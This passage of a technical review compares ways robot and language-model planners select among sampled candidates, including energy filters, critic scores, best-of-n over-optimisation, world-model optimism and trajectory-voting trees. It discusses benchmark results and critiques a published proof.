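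The program then discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy. From the rest, it picks the plan with the highest J − λE, where J is the critic's score and E is the energy. Yuan Lu's team used K = 10 and λ = 0.1 on every task and chose these values without looking at test results.

Both choices limit what the method can catch. A wall-crossing 20 steps ahead doesn't affect the energy, so the method can only catch it in a later plan. The filter also removes a fixed share of candidates, regardless of how many are defective. If only 15% of plans are sound, as in the hardest ant-maze task of the first section, about 42 of 50 candidates are defective. Even with a perfect energy score, the filter would remove only ten of them, and only the small penalty λE would count against the other 32.

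#### How well SAGE works

Yuan Lu's team first tested the energy on recorded trajectories that they had corrupted. They shuffled the actions within a short stretch and left the states alone, so the actions no longer matched the movements. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted step has higher energy than a randomly chosen intact one, where chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.94 in AntMaze, 0.98 in the kitchen and in simulated walking, and 0.99 in Maze2D.

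A related test compared SAGE with simpler ways of predicting the next state. In Maze2D, linear regression matched SAGE at 0.99, so the encoder adds nothing there. In the kitchen environment, linear regression reached only 0.83, while SAGE reached 0.99.

These tests are easier than judging generated plans because every state came from a real recording and only the actions were wrong. In a generated plan, the states themselves may be impossible, and the inverse dynamics model fits each action to them as closely as it can. The tests show that the energy responds to mismatched actions, but the figures may not hold for generated plans. More direct evidence comes from a maze with 500 candidates, where SAGE avoided wall-crossing plans that the critic alone had selected.

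On 18 benchmark tasks, SAGE raised the average score from 95.59 to 97.69, based on 500 test episodes per task:

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking | 9 | 1.59 | 1.16 to 2.02 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 3.75 | 3.21 to 4.29 |
| AntMaze | 4 | 2.90 | 0.46 to 5.34 |
| Maze2D | 3 | 1.47 | −0.54 to 3.47 |
| All | 18 | 2.10 | 1.42 to 2.78 |

The Maze2D gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.152). Yuan Lu's team point out that scores on two of the three mazes were already near their ceiling. Almost all of the kitchen gain comes from one dataset, where the score rose from 90.0 to 96.6, compared with a rise of 0.9 on the other.

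The overall gain is real for the tested planner, since both selection rules used the same generator and critic, but it is small next to other sources of variation. The original Diffusion Veteran study reported an average score of 96.8 over the same 18 tasks, 1.2 points above the baseline version that Yuan Lu's team trained. SAGE's lead over those published scores is smaller, at 0.9 points. The confidence intervals account for variation between test episodes but not between training runs.

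### Filtering first or adding the scores

With two scores, a program can add them or filter plans by one and rank those that pass by the other. Cieślak and Łubiński compared such rules on a design task in which a language model proposed engine parts for 3D printing. Each part had to be feasible, meaning printable and small enough for the available space, and close to a target mass. One learned score estimated whether a part was feasible, and another estimated how close its mass was to the target.

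After the language model was trained further on pairs of better and worse designs, 87% of its single designs were feasible, but only 9.5% also met the mass target. In 46.0% of cases, a set of 16 designs contained at least one that met both requirements. The default selection rule picked such a design in only 11.2% of cases, barely better than a random pick. Discarding designs with an estimated feasibility below 50% and then picking the one with the smallest mass error succeeded in 43.9% of cases.

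Adding the scores did poorly even after rescaling. Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted that sums of rescaled scores would achieve less than half of the possible improvement over a single draw, and that filters would achieve more than 85%. Both predictions held, except that averaging the two rankings achieved 53%.

Adding a feasibility score to other scores can select the wrong design, because the feasibility score still varies among feasible designs, where the differences no longer matter. Suppose two printable designs have feasibility scores of 9 and 6, and mass scores of 1 and 3. The first has the higher sum, 10 to 9, although the second is closer to the target mass. A feasibility filter keeps both designs, and ranking them by mass score then selects the second.

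A weighted sum of the two scores can work if the weights are right. Cieślak and Łubiński later found that a sum with a fixed weight of 0.005 did as well as filtering. But finding that weight requires examples with known outcomes, while a filter needs only a threshold. The weight may also stop working if the scale of either score changes. SAGE filters first and then uses a sum in which feasibility has a small weight.

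Filtering brought the success rate close to coverage, so most of the remaining failures were sets that contained no good design. The next table shows how often filtering and ranking found a good design as the number of samples grew, with one run for each version of the language model.

| Designs sampled | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 26.5% |
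| 16 | 20.4% | 45.2% |
| 32 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 39.1% | 56.1% |

The gains flattened because some requests were much harder than others, as with the coverage curves in the previous section. The trained model with 16 samples outperformed the untrained model with 64.

Filtering helps only when good and bad candidates differ in feasibility. Cieślak and Łubiński also tested school maths problems, where an answer had to be correct and in the right format. After training, 98% of answers had the right format, so there was almost nothing to filter. Sets of 16 answers contained a good one for 93.3% of problems, but the summed score selected one for only 67.3%. Ranking by the correctness score alone did no better (67.0%), so the weak point was the correctness score itself.

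A learned filter can also get worse when it is retrained. In the heartbeat experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the feasibility filter on new output from improved language models, using whether the whole task had succeeded as the label. The share of chosen procedures that broke a limit rose from about 15% to between 16% and 21%, depending on the language model and the type of filter. The labels did not separate feasibility from accuracy, and the improved models produced too few infeasible procedures for the filter to learn much from. Correct feasibility labels alone did not always prevent the increase, but adding older candidates, which included more failures, did.

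### Scoring by the model's own confidence

A planner can also rank its candidates without a separate scorer, using the probabilities it computes while generating them. In the simple version described in the previous section, PlanDiv used the most probable of four candidates. This achieved just over half of the possible gain over a single candidate.

MG-Select, a 2025 method for vision-language-action models, uses a more elaborate measure than raw probability, which can be high simply because a movement is common in the training data. It runs the same model a second time with the instruction and the robot's state partly or wholly hidden. It then measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions. MG-Select picks the candidate with the largest difference, because a large difference means that the instruction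 and the robot's state strongly influenced the choice of movement.

This avoids training a critic, but it measures the model's confidence rather than the plan's feasibility. If the model has learned something wrong about an obstacle, it can be as confident in a movement that hits the obstacle as in one that avoids it. The same error then affects both the candidates and their scores.

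## When an imperfect score makes extra samples useless or harmful

A scorer that makes mistakes can cancel the benefit of drawing more plans. The effect is easiest to calculate for a pass/fail test. Suppose a program draws plans one at a time and executes the first one that passes. A sound plan passes with probability t and a defective one with probability f. Each draw then has a chance pt of giving a sound plan that passes and a chance (1 − p)f of giving a defective plan that passes. More draws make it more likely that something passes, but the mix of passing plans stays the same, so the success rate never exceeds

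pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table shows the results for p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, which put the ceiling at 83%.

| Maximum number of draws | Executes a sound plan | Executes a defective plan | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 4 | 54% | 11% | 35% |
| 16 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| No limit | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Going from one draw to 16 makes both success and the execution of a defective plan about four times as likely. Passing fewer defective plans raises the ceiling on success far more than passing more sound ones. Cutting the share of defective plans that pass (f) to 0.005 raises the ceiling to 98%, while raising the share of sound plans that pass (t) to 1 leaves it at 83%. The ceiling also falls steeply when sound plans are rare, to 16% with p = 0.01 and the original test.

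Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument for language models in their 2024 paper *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Their main case is computer programs, which are tested on a set of trial runs, and an incorrect program can pass all of them.

Extra draws do the most damage on hard inputs. For the robot from the coverage section, half of all plans are feasible in 90% of states, but only one in a thousand is feasible in the other 10%, the hard states. In a hard state, a plan that passes this test has a 98% chance of being defective. With one draw, the robot executes a defective plan in 5% of hard states. With up to 64 draws, it does so in 95% of them, because a defective plan eventually passes the test. If executing a defective plan loses as much as executing a sound one gains, and doing nothing has no gain or loss, the best limit is seven draws. Beyond that, each further draw adds more losses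 in hard states than gains in easy ones.

### The best sound plan against the best defective one

Success levels off with a pass/fail test because the test treats all passing plans alike. A graded score still ranks the top candidates, so success can keep rising toward 100% or fall toward zero as more samples are drawn. Yano and colleagues worked out which of these happens for language-model answers, and the same reasoning applies to plans. Best-of-n picks a sound plan only if a sound candidate outscores every defective one.

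With two candidates, the score affects whether the selected plan is sound only when one candidate is sound and the other defective. Adding a second candidate therefore helps if a sound plan outscores a defective one more than half the time. With many candidates, the selection depends on the highest score among the sound plans and the highest among the defective ones. If each kind's scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The second term grows without limit as m increases, so the kind of plan with the larger σ eventually has the highest score, whatever the means.

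This gives four patterns:

| Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores | Success as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | Sound plans | Rises throughout |
| Defective plans | Sound plans | Falls, then rises |
| Sound plans | Defective plans | Rises, then falls |
| Defective plans | Defective plans | Falls throughout |

A rise followed by a fall is over-optimisation. A small trial can easily miss it, because the score works well at first. Yano and colleagues estimate where the turn comes by finding the n at which the two highest scores are about equal:

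n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)),

where c stands for sound (correct) plans and w for defective (wrong) ones. Suppose the means differ by 1 and σc = 1. Then n* is about 7 if σw = 1.5 and about 259 if σw = 1.3, so a modest change in spread moves the crossover a long way. The next table gives the success rate of best-of-n in both cases, calculated from the full Gaussian distributions on the assumption that half of all plans are sound.

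| Candidates | σw = 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) | σw = 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 68% |
| 16 | 61% | 71% |
| 64 | 50% | 69% |
| 256 | 36% | 64% |

With σw = 1.5, success peaks at about five candidates, close to n*. With σw = 1.3, it peaks at around 16, far below n*, because the highest-scoring defective plan starts winning more often long before it wins half the time. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover, not as the best n. The formula also leaves out p, the probability that a plan is sound. If only one plan in five is sound and σw = 1.3, the highest defective score is on average above the highest sound score at 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates.

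The conditions for over-optimisation are common in practice. Yano and colleagues applied six learned scorers to the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected. They report each scorer's average score statistics for three combinations of problem set and language model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores in 16.

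Even so, overall accuracy usually kept rising with more samples. With one of the smaller scorers, it rose from 32.6% with 32 answers to 37.3% with 8,192. But on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified over-optimisation, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some of that drop is due to selection, because they chose those problems for showing the effect. Still, the result shows that average accuracy can rise even when extra samples do harm on a group of problems.

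#### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues also turned the formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. As the scores come in, a program fits two overlapping Gaussian curves to them. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones, so it needs no labels. If the wrong-answer curve is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers drawn so far, the program stops and uses the highest-scoring answer.

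In the most favourable tabulated result, with a limit of 8,192 answers, the rule raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0% and cut the number of samples by 32%. On the problems with over-optimisation, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.6%. With other scorers, the rule cut samples by 21–28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

The rule never stops sampling before 32 samples, because the approximation behind it is too rough for smaller numbers. In the example with σw = 1.5, success is already falling by that point. Many robot planners draw only 4 to 50 candidates, so the rule would rarely stop them early. The rule also fails if defective plans have the higher mean score, because it then swaps the labels of the two curves.

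The Gaussian assumption is another weakness, because n* depends on the extreme scores, which the program estimates from the shape of the rest. For the same small scorer, a Gaussian curve passed a standard test of fit for 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. A skewed Gaussian passed for 65% and 43%. The formula for n* is therefore less general than the argument about highest scores, which holds for almost any smooth distribution.

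### Critics that pick the wrong robot movements

In planning, large sets of candidates are risky because they are more likely to contain a rare plan that the critic badly overrates. Suppose one plan in 500 takes a shortcut through a wall, and the critic ranks any such plan first. The chance of selecting a shortcut is then 10% with 50 candidates and 63% with 500.

Yuan Lu's team designed SAGE's 500-candidate maze test to provoke this failure. They present the result in a figure and give no failure rate, so the test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

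SAGE's penalty for implausible transitions makes its score conservative by marking down plans unlike anything in the recordings. But Yuan Lu's team lost good plans along with bad ones when they discarded too many candidates, and when they made the penalty too strong, the program chose plans that were easy to predict over plans that earned more reward.

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse failure. The test used MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model with 5.5 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with altered scenes. At each decision, the model generated several short sequences of movements, and the program executed the one with the highest critic score. This score was already conservative, because it was the average of ten critics' predictions minus half their standard deviation, which penalized movements on which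 the critics disagreed.

The table shows success rates in percent for the four groups of tasks. The last column gives the results of a method that uses the same critics to make small corrections instead of choosing among candidates.

| Tasks | No critic | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Small corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
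| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 77.4 |
| Long tasks | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 |

Meanwhile, the predicted advantage of the chosen movements kept growing. On the goal tasks, the gap between the winner's score and the average candidate's score doubled as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 16. Kim and colleagues checked that the program had not reversed the ranking and that the candidates were independent. They attribute the collapse to over-optimisation, arguing that the critics are reliable only near their training data and that taking the highest score favours unusual movements the critics overrate.

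That explanation fits the trend from 4 to 16 candidates, but choosing from four already did far worse than taking the first candidate. A score that ranks pairs correctly more often than not should help when there are only a few candidates, so the critics probably ranked this model's movements worse than chance.

Even that does not fully explain the numbers. If each movement were simply good or bad, and one bad movement ruined the attempt, always picking the worst of four would still succeed on at least 0.83⁴, or 47%, of the object tasks. Kim and colleagues measured 1%. The chosen movements probably erred in similar ways each time, so the errors added up and took the robot into situations from which the model could not recover.

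Drawing fewer candidates would not have fixed this system, since even four was far too many, but it can make a difference in other systems. Kim and colleagues also tested best-of-n with two other robot models, which gave nine groups of tasks in all. They tried 4, 8 and 16 candidates on each group and kept the number that worked best, which was never 16.

#### Small corrections in place of selection

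The corrections in the last column come from a small network that Kim and colleagues trained using the critics. The network learns how a slight change to a half-generated movement would affect the critics' score for the finished one. While the robot model generates a movement, the network pushes each step slightly toward a higher score. The result stays close to what the model would have produced on its own, where the critics' scores are most likely to be accurate.

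On MolmoAct2, the corrections raised success by only 1.1 percentage points overall. This gain is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the critics provided any useful information about this model. Small corrections avoided the harm mainly because they changed little.

The case for corrections is stronger with SmolVLA, a smaller robot model. Across four groups of tasks, corrections raised its average success rate from 67.9% to 71.5%, while best-of-n raised it to only 68.4%. On a real robot arm with a fine-tuned MolmoAct2 and newly trained critics, corrections raised the success rate from 67% to 84% over 75 paired trials. Kim and colleagues did not try best-of-n on the real arm.

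### Searching harder against a predictor

Some planners score a plan with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change under a given sequence of actions. The score is the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as a planner searches harder for plans that minimize this distance.

Liu and colleagues' planner starts with random action sequences for an ant-like robot in a maze and adjusts them in up to 90 small steps, each of which lowers the predicted distance to the goal. At 720 points, they stopped the search at different stages, executed the plans in a simulator and measured the real distance to the goal. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, reached 22.8 after 30 and rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and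 real distances, which they call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first few steps, the search was lowering the predicted distance mostly by exploiting errors in the world model.

They then tested whether the same world model could still rank good plans above bad ones. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's ranking.

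| Source of the eight plans | How often the model picked the best | Real distance of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the 90-step search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements from similar states | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| New samples from a generator aimed at the goal | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A random pick finds the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking was useless for plans that the search had already optimized against the model's score, although it was informative for plans from other sources. The recorded movements show that an accurate ranking is not enough. The model ranked them most accurately, but they were not aimed at the goal, so even its top pick ended far from the target.

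Sampling from a generator optimizes the score much less strongly than adjusting a plan step by step, which favors best-of-n. Choosing among 100 fresh samples left the robot 20.2 from its target at the 720 points, closer than any stage of the search did. On complete maze runs, a single sample succeeded 44.7% of the time, the original search 67.6% and selection among many samples 78.7%.

Short corrections added more to the success rate. Liu and colleagues let the planner adjust every sample for five steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original sample, and then chose among the adjusted plans. Success rose to 89.1% with a smaller set of candidates. In a separate test on one world model, success rose from 84.0% with no correction steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 91.3% with 10 and 90.7% with 20.

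Correction does not always improve results. In one version of a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a single uncorrected sample succeeded every time, so there were no failures to correct. Selecting among uncorrected samples also succeeded every time, but with five correction steps and fewer candidates, success fell to 92.0%.

### Finding out which step fails

A planner can fail because it never finds a good plan or because it finds one and chooses another, and a low success rate alone does not distinguish the two. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated these causes by executing every candidate plan left at the end of each search. They tested two published world models on simulated tasks, with 144 episodes per task. The planners used the cross-entropy method, which samples repeatedly around the best plans so far. A small search ran five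 rounds of 64 samples, and a wide one ran 30 rounds of 300.

A plan can fail in three ways:

- **Coverage:** none of the final candidates would succeed.
- **Selection:** at least one would succeed, but the score ranks a failing plan first.
- **Execution:** the top-scored plan would succeed, but the planner does something else. These planners execute the average of their best-scored candidates, and the average can fail where a single candidate would work.

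The table shows the results in percent for JEPA-WM, one of the world models, when the robot follows a single plan to the end. In PointMaze a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, in Push-T a tool has to push a T-shaped block into position, and in Wall an agent has to pass through a door.

| Task | Search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
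| PointMaze | Small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | Wide | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | Small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | Wide | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | Small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall | Wide | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

After a small search in PointMaze, the main problem was selection, with a gap of 34 percentage points. On the other two tasks, the main problem was coverage, because most episodes had no successful candidate to choose. Executing the averaged plan instead of the top-scored one made a smaller difference. After the small search, the averaged plan succeeded less often than the top-scored one in Push-T (12.5%) and more often in PointMaze (61.8%).

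After a wide search, the top-scored candidate did about as well as one picked at random. The score was still useful because it had guided 30 rounds of search, and the wider search raised success on all three tasks. By the last round, the remaining candidates scored well for much the same reasons, so the score did little to distinguish between them. More search against an imperfect score can therefore help even when the final choice adds nothing.

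To find the source of the ranking errors, Zhang and Li also repeated the ranking with pictures of the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. In PointMaze this removed nearly all of the error, so the predictions were at fault. In Push-T it removed very little, so the fault was in how the planner measured distance to the goal.

Zhang and Li tried to fix the score by training one new scorer for PointMaze and another for Push-T. Both ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the original score, but neither raised the success rate. Replanning after every action was more effective, raising success in PointMaze with the small search from 61.8% to 89.6%.

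Extra samples are also useless when the candidates all lead to the same result. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot model that generates each movement together with a picture of what the scene will look like afterward. At each of 48 decision points in simulated kitchen tasks, they executed 16 candidates and let the same model finish the task after each one. A random pick succeeded 68.9% of the time, and a perfect choice would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. At 42 of the 48 points, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so no score could have made a difference there.

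They also ran full tasks with 17 scoring rules, each choosing among four candidates. The rules included a learned value, measures of picture quality and ratings from a vision-language model. A single sample succeeded in 65.9% of runs and the best rule in 66.8%, a difference well within chance. Two of the rules based on a vision-language model gave all four candidates the same score in 60% and 79% of decisions, respectively, so the program took the first candidate.

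### Combining several scorers

If a score's errors are partly random, averaging several scorers should reduce them. This matters most when many candidates are nearly tied, because the winner is often the one whose error raised its score most. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the winner of four equally good candidates is overrated by about 1.0σ on average, the winner of 50 by 2.2σ and the winner of 500 by 3.0σ. Averaging three scorers with independent errors reduces the overrating for 500 candidates to about 1.8σ. An error that raises all candidates' scores equally is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking.

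In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with world models. They trained three copies of the same model with different random seeds. Each copy predicts how far from the goal each candidate will end, and the program rescales the predictions so that all three copies count equally. It then adds a penalty for disagreement among the copies to each candidate's average distance and picks the candidate with the lowest total.

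In Push-T with replanning, a single copy succeeded in 89.6% of runs. Success was 89.3% when that copy drew three times as many samples, and 92.0% when three copies were combined. Both methods used the same number of model evaluations, so in this test combining copies was a better use of compute than drawing more samples. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 5.3.

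Push-T was a favourable case for combining copies. Across the nine comparisons that Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues registered in advance, combining copies raised success by 0.5 points on average and helped in six. The evidence for penalising disagreement is mixed. On fixed sets of candidates, the combined copies chose better than a single copy in 12 of 18 settings with the penalty and 16 of 18 without it. In the full Push-T runs, however, the version with the penalty did slightly better, at 92.0% against 90.8%.

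Combining models helps less when they share errors. When Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues compared two copies of the same model, at most 28% of their ranking error was independent, and for some models almost none was. Copies trained by different methods shared less of their error, and combining them tended to help more, though not by a statistically clear margin on any one task. Shared errors may also explain why ten critics did not protect MolmoAct2. If all ten overrate the same unusual movements, their average does too, and penalizing disagreement doesn't correct this because the critics agree.

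## Merging sampled trajectories into a tree and following the heaviest branch

Most of the methods so far choose a plan by its score, and choosing by a bad score can be worse than not scoring at all. The Trajectory Aggregation Tree of Feng and colleagues draws many plans from an existing diffusion planner and, without scoring them, merges those that begin alike and follows the branch that most of them share. Sound plans often resemble each other, so if wall-crossing plans are rare, they should end up on branches that few plans share. The method needs no map, critic or extra training, and relies entirely on how often the planner produces each kind of step.

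### How the tree works

Each node of the tree stands for one future moment. It holds the similar states that different plans predict for that moment, a weight for each state and their weighted average. The root is the robot's current state. At every step of an episode:

1. The diffusion planner draws a batch of plans from the current state.
2. The program traces each plan down the tree from the root. At each level, it compares the plan's next state with the children of the node it has reached, and merges the state into the most similar child if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
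3. If no child is similar enough, the rest of the plan becomes a new branch.
4. The program adds up the weights in each child of the root, and the robot takes the step that leads to the heaviest child.
5. That child becomes the new root, and the program deletes all the other branches.

The similarity of two states u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The threshold was 0.9995 in the mazes, which allows an angle of about 1.8 degrees. In block stacking and the walking tasks it was 0.998 or 0.995, which allows angles up to about 5.7 degrees.

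A state t steps into its plan has weight λ^t, so predictions further ahead count for less. Feng and colleagues used λ = 0.98. Plans from earlier batches stay in the tree if they passed through the chosen child, and their later states are then compared with the first steps of new plans. The discount affects only decisions that mix batches, because the first steps of plans in a single batch all have weight 0.98. A plan drawn ten steps ago still counts 82% as much as a new one, whereas an ordinary closed-loop planner would have discarded it. In one walking task with 32 new plans per step, an average of 49 plans took part in each decision.

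The old plans are a biased sample because the program keeps only those that match its previous choices. If the robot has just taken a wrong turn, every old plan still in the tree includes that turn.

The tree also works with open-loop planning, where the robot follows the heaviest branch of a single batch to the end.

### An example with five plans

Suppose a robot stands at (4, 4), measured in metres from the corner of a room, and its goal is at (8, 4). A wall at x = 5.5 blocks the direct way, running from y = 2.5 to y = 5.5. The planner draws five plans:

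| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5) | (5, 6) | (6, 6) | Around the top |
| B | (4.1, 5) | (5, 6.1) | (6, 6) | Around the top |
| C | (4, 5.1) | (5.1, 6.1) | (6, 6) | Around the top |
| D | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | (6, 2) | Around the bottom |
| E | (4, 5) | (5, 5) | (6, 5) | Through the wall |

The first steps of A and B have a similarity of 0.99993, so they merge, and the first steps of C and E merge with them. D's first step has a similarity of only 0.97 to A's, so it starts its own branch. The merged node weighs 4 × 0.98 = 3.92, and D's node weighs 0.98. The robot moves to the average of the four merged positions, about (4.03, 5.03), and the program deletes D.

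At the next level, A, B and C merge again, with a total weight of 3 × 0.98² = 2.88. E's (5, 5) is too different from the others to merge, so it forms a separate node with a weight of 0.96. If the program drew no more plans, the robot would follow A, B and C around the wall.

The method rejects E without detecting that it hits a wall. E loses because no other plan shares its branch, and D lost for the same reason even though it was sound. E's vote still helped at the first step, before the plan went wrong. Because the method compares steps rather than whole plans, a defective plan can contribute a good beginning.

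In closed-loop planning, the robot would now draw five new plans. Suppose three of them cut through the wall at (5, 5) and two go around the top. Among the new plans alone, the route through the wall would win three votes to two. With the old plans included, the route around the top wins, with a weight of 2 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.96 = 4.84 against 3 × 0.98 + 0.96 = 3.90 for the route through the wall.

Cosine similarity can also merge states that don't belong together, because it ignores distance from the origin. A sixth plan heading straight for the wall at (5, 4) would merge with D's (4, 3), since the two points lie in almost the same direction from the corner of the room and their similarity, 0.99951, is just above the threshold. In the actual mazes, states also include the agent's velocity and previous action, which should prevent many such mergers. Lee and Choi use the same measure in LoMAP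 to find similar recordings and warn that it may work poorly for very high-dimensional inputs such as images.

### Benchmark results

Feng and colleagues added the tree to Diffuser and compared the scores:

| Tasks | Diffuser | Diffuser with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 113.9 | 114.5 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 121.5 | 130.7 |
| Maze2D, large maze | 123.0 | 133.4 |
| The same three mazes with random goals (average) | 129.4 | 136.2 |
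| Block stacking (average of three tasks) | 51.4 | 60.2 |
| Simulated walking (average of nine tasks) | 77.5 | 81.3 |

The gain in the U-shaped maze was smaller than its standard error of 1.2. The larger mazes gained around 10 points each, which fits the idea that the tree helps more where the planner makes more mistakes. The tree also raised the block-stacking average of Decision Diffuser, a planner that takes the desired outcome as an input, from 56.6 to 65.1. Scores were higher with the tree in all 30 comparisons, counting every task and planner separately. Chance is very unlikely to produce that pattern, but the experiments leave some doubt about what caused the gains.

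Feng and colleagues reran the original planners only for block stacking and copied the other baseline scores from earlier papers, so small differences in setup could account for part of the gap between the tree and the baselines. In Maze2D, the tree combined 128 plans, while the original Diffuser followed only one. In the walking tasks, however, Diffuser generates 64 plans at each step and the tree used only 32, so the gain there can't come from drawing more plans.

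Voting accounts for only part of the improvement over the original planner. In some walking tasks, the program also started the next round of denoising from the heaviest branch. On one of these tasks, this combination scored 82.6, compared with 79.4 when the tree chose the actions but denoising started from earlier plans as usual. The original planner scored 74.3.

The tables also report reward or stacking success, not how often the robot attempts an infeasible action. Merging similar states averages out small errors, which could improve a walking robot's score even if none of its plans was infeasible. The evidence that the tree removes wall-crossings consists of pictures of individual cases. Lee and Choi measured feasibility more directly for their own method, LoMAP. In the walking tasks, they compared each planned next state with the one the simulator produces for the same action, and LoMAP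 reduced the error on all nine datasets.

LoMAP also scored higher than the tree's published results in the large maze (151.9 against 133.4) and slightly higher on the walking tasks (82.8 against 81.3). The large-maze comparison is uneven because Lee and Choi used plans of 256 steps there, while Diffuser's usual length is 384. A plan that has to reach the goal sooner may earn more reward for that reason alone. In the medium maze with random goals, the tree scored higher (135.4 against 129.1).

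### The proof and its gaps

Feng and colleagues also try to prove that the tree yields a defective step less often than a single plan would, and that the probability of a defective step tends to zero as the number of plans grows. They assume that n plans vote with equal weight and that each is independently defective at this step with the same probability ε, which is below one half.

As a worst case, they suppose that all the defective plans agree with each other. A defective node can then win if at least half of the plans are defective, which has probability

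Σ C(n, m) ε^m (1 − ε)^(n−m), summed from m = ⌈n/2⌉ to n.

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m plans out of n. They then replace this sum with a normal approximation,

½ [1 − erf((n/2 − nε) / √(2nε(1 − ε)))],

where erf is the error function, which gives areas under a normal curve. This expression falls toward zero as n grows. For n = 2, it is a convex function of ε that rises from 0 at ε = 0 to one half at ε = ½, so in between it lies below ε. Since it only gets smaller for larger n, they conclude that the tree's error is below ε for every n above 1.

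However, the approximation is not an upper bound and is much too low for small n. The table shows both versions for ε = 0.1.

| Plans | Normal approximation | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0086 |
| 11 | 0.000005 | 0.0003 |

With two plans, the exact sum is nearly twice ε because it counts every tie as an error. If the program broke ties at random, the error would be exactly 0.1, so the second plan would not help. For three or more plans in the table, the error is below ε but well above the approximation.

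The Chernoff bound closes this gap for large n. It shows that the exact sum never exceeds (4ε(1 − ε))^(n/2), which is 0.6^n when ε = 0.1, so the sum tends to zero as n grows for any fixed ε below one half.

#### Sound plans that disagree

The more serious problem is that a defective node can win with fewer defective plans than the supposed worst case assumes. That case requires at least half of the plans to be defective, which is correct only if all the sound plans end up in one node. Suppose 35% of plans share the same defect and the other 65% split evenly over three good routes. Each good route has about 22% of the weight, so the defective node wins. Drawing more plans then pushes the probability of choosing that node toward 1 instead of 0.

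With k equally popular good routes, a shared defect becomes the heaviest branch as the number of samples grows if ε is above 1/(k + 1), which is 25% for three routes and 10% for nine. A strict similarity threshold makes this more likely because it can put slightly different versions of the same good route in separate nodes. A loose threshold keeps those versions together but can also merge sound and defective states, and the robot then heads for their average.

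Disagreement among defective plans makes a sound plan more likely to be selected. If 60% of plans are defective but each in a different way, and the other 40% share one good route, that route is easily the heaviest branch. The result depends on how much the sound plans agree compared with the defective ones, which ε alone doesn't determine.

#### States where most plans fail

The proof also treats ε as fixed, but it varies between situations. In the large maze, the wall-crossing figure that Lee and Choi report for Diffuser rose from 0.50 with 10 plans to 0.62 with 20 and 0.66 with 30. Because the figure rises with the number of plans, it probably measures the share of start-and-goal pairs with at least one bad plan. If every pair had the same ε, it would have reached 0.75 with 20 plans and 0.88 with 30. The slower rise suggests that some pairs almost never produce a bad plan while others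 often do.

If more than half of the plans share a defect, voting makes that defect more likely than it would be in a single plan. On the hardest of the giant ant-maze tasks that Lee, Luo and colleagues used, 85% of CompDiffuser's plans crossed a wall. If they all went wrong at the same junction in the same way, a majority vote among five plans would select a path through the wall 97% of the time.

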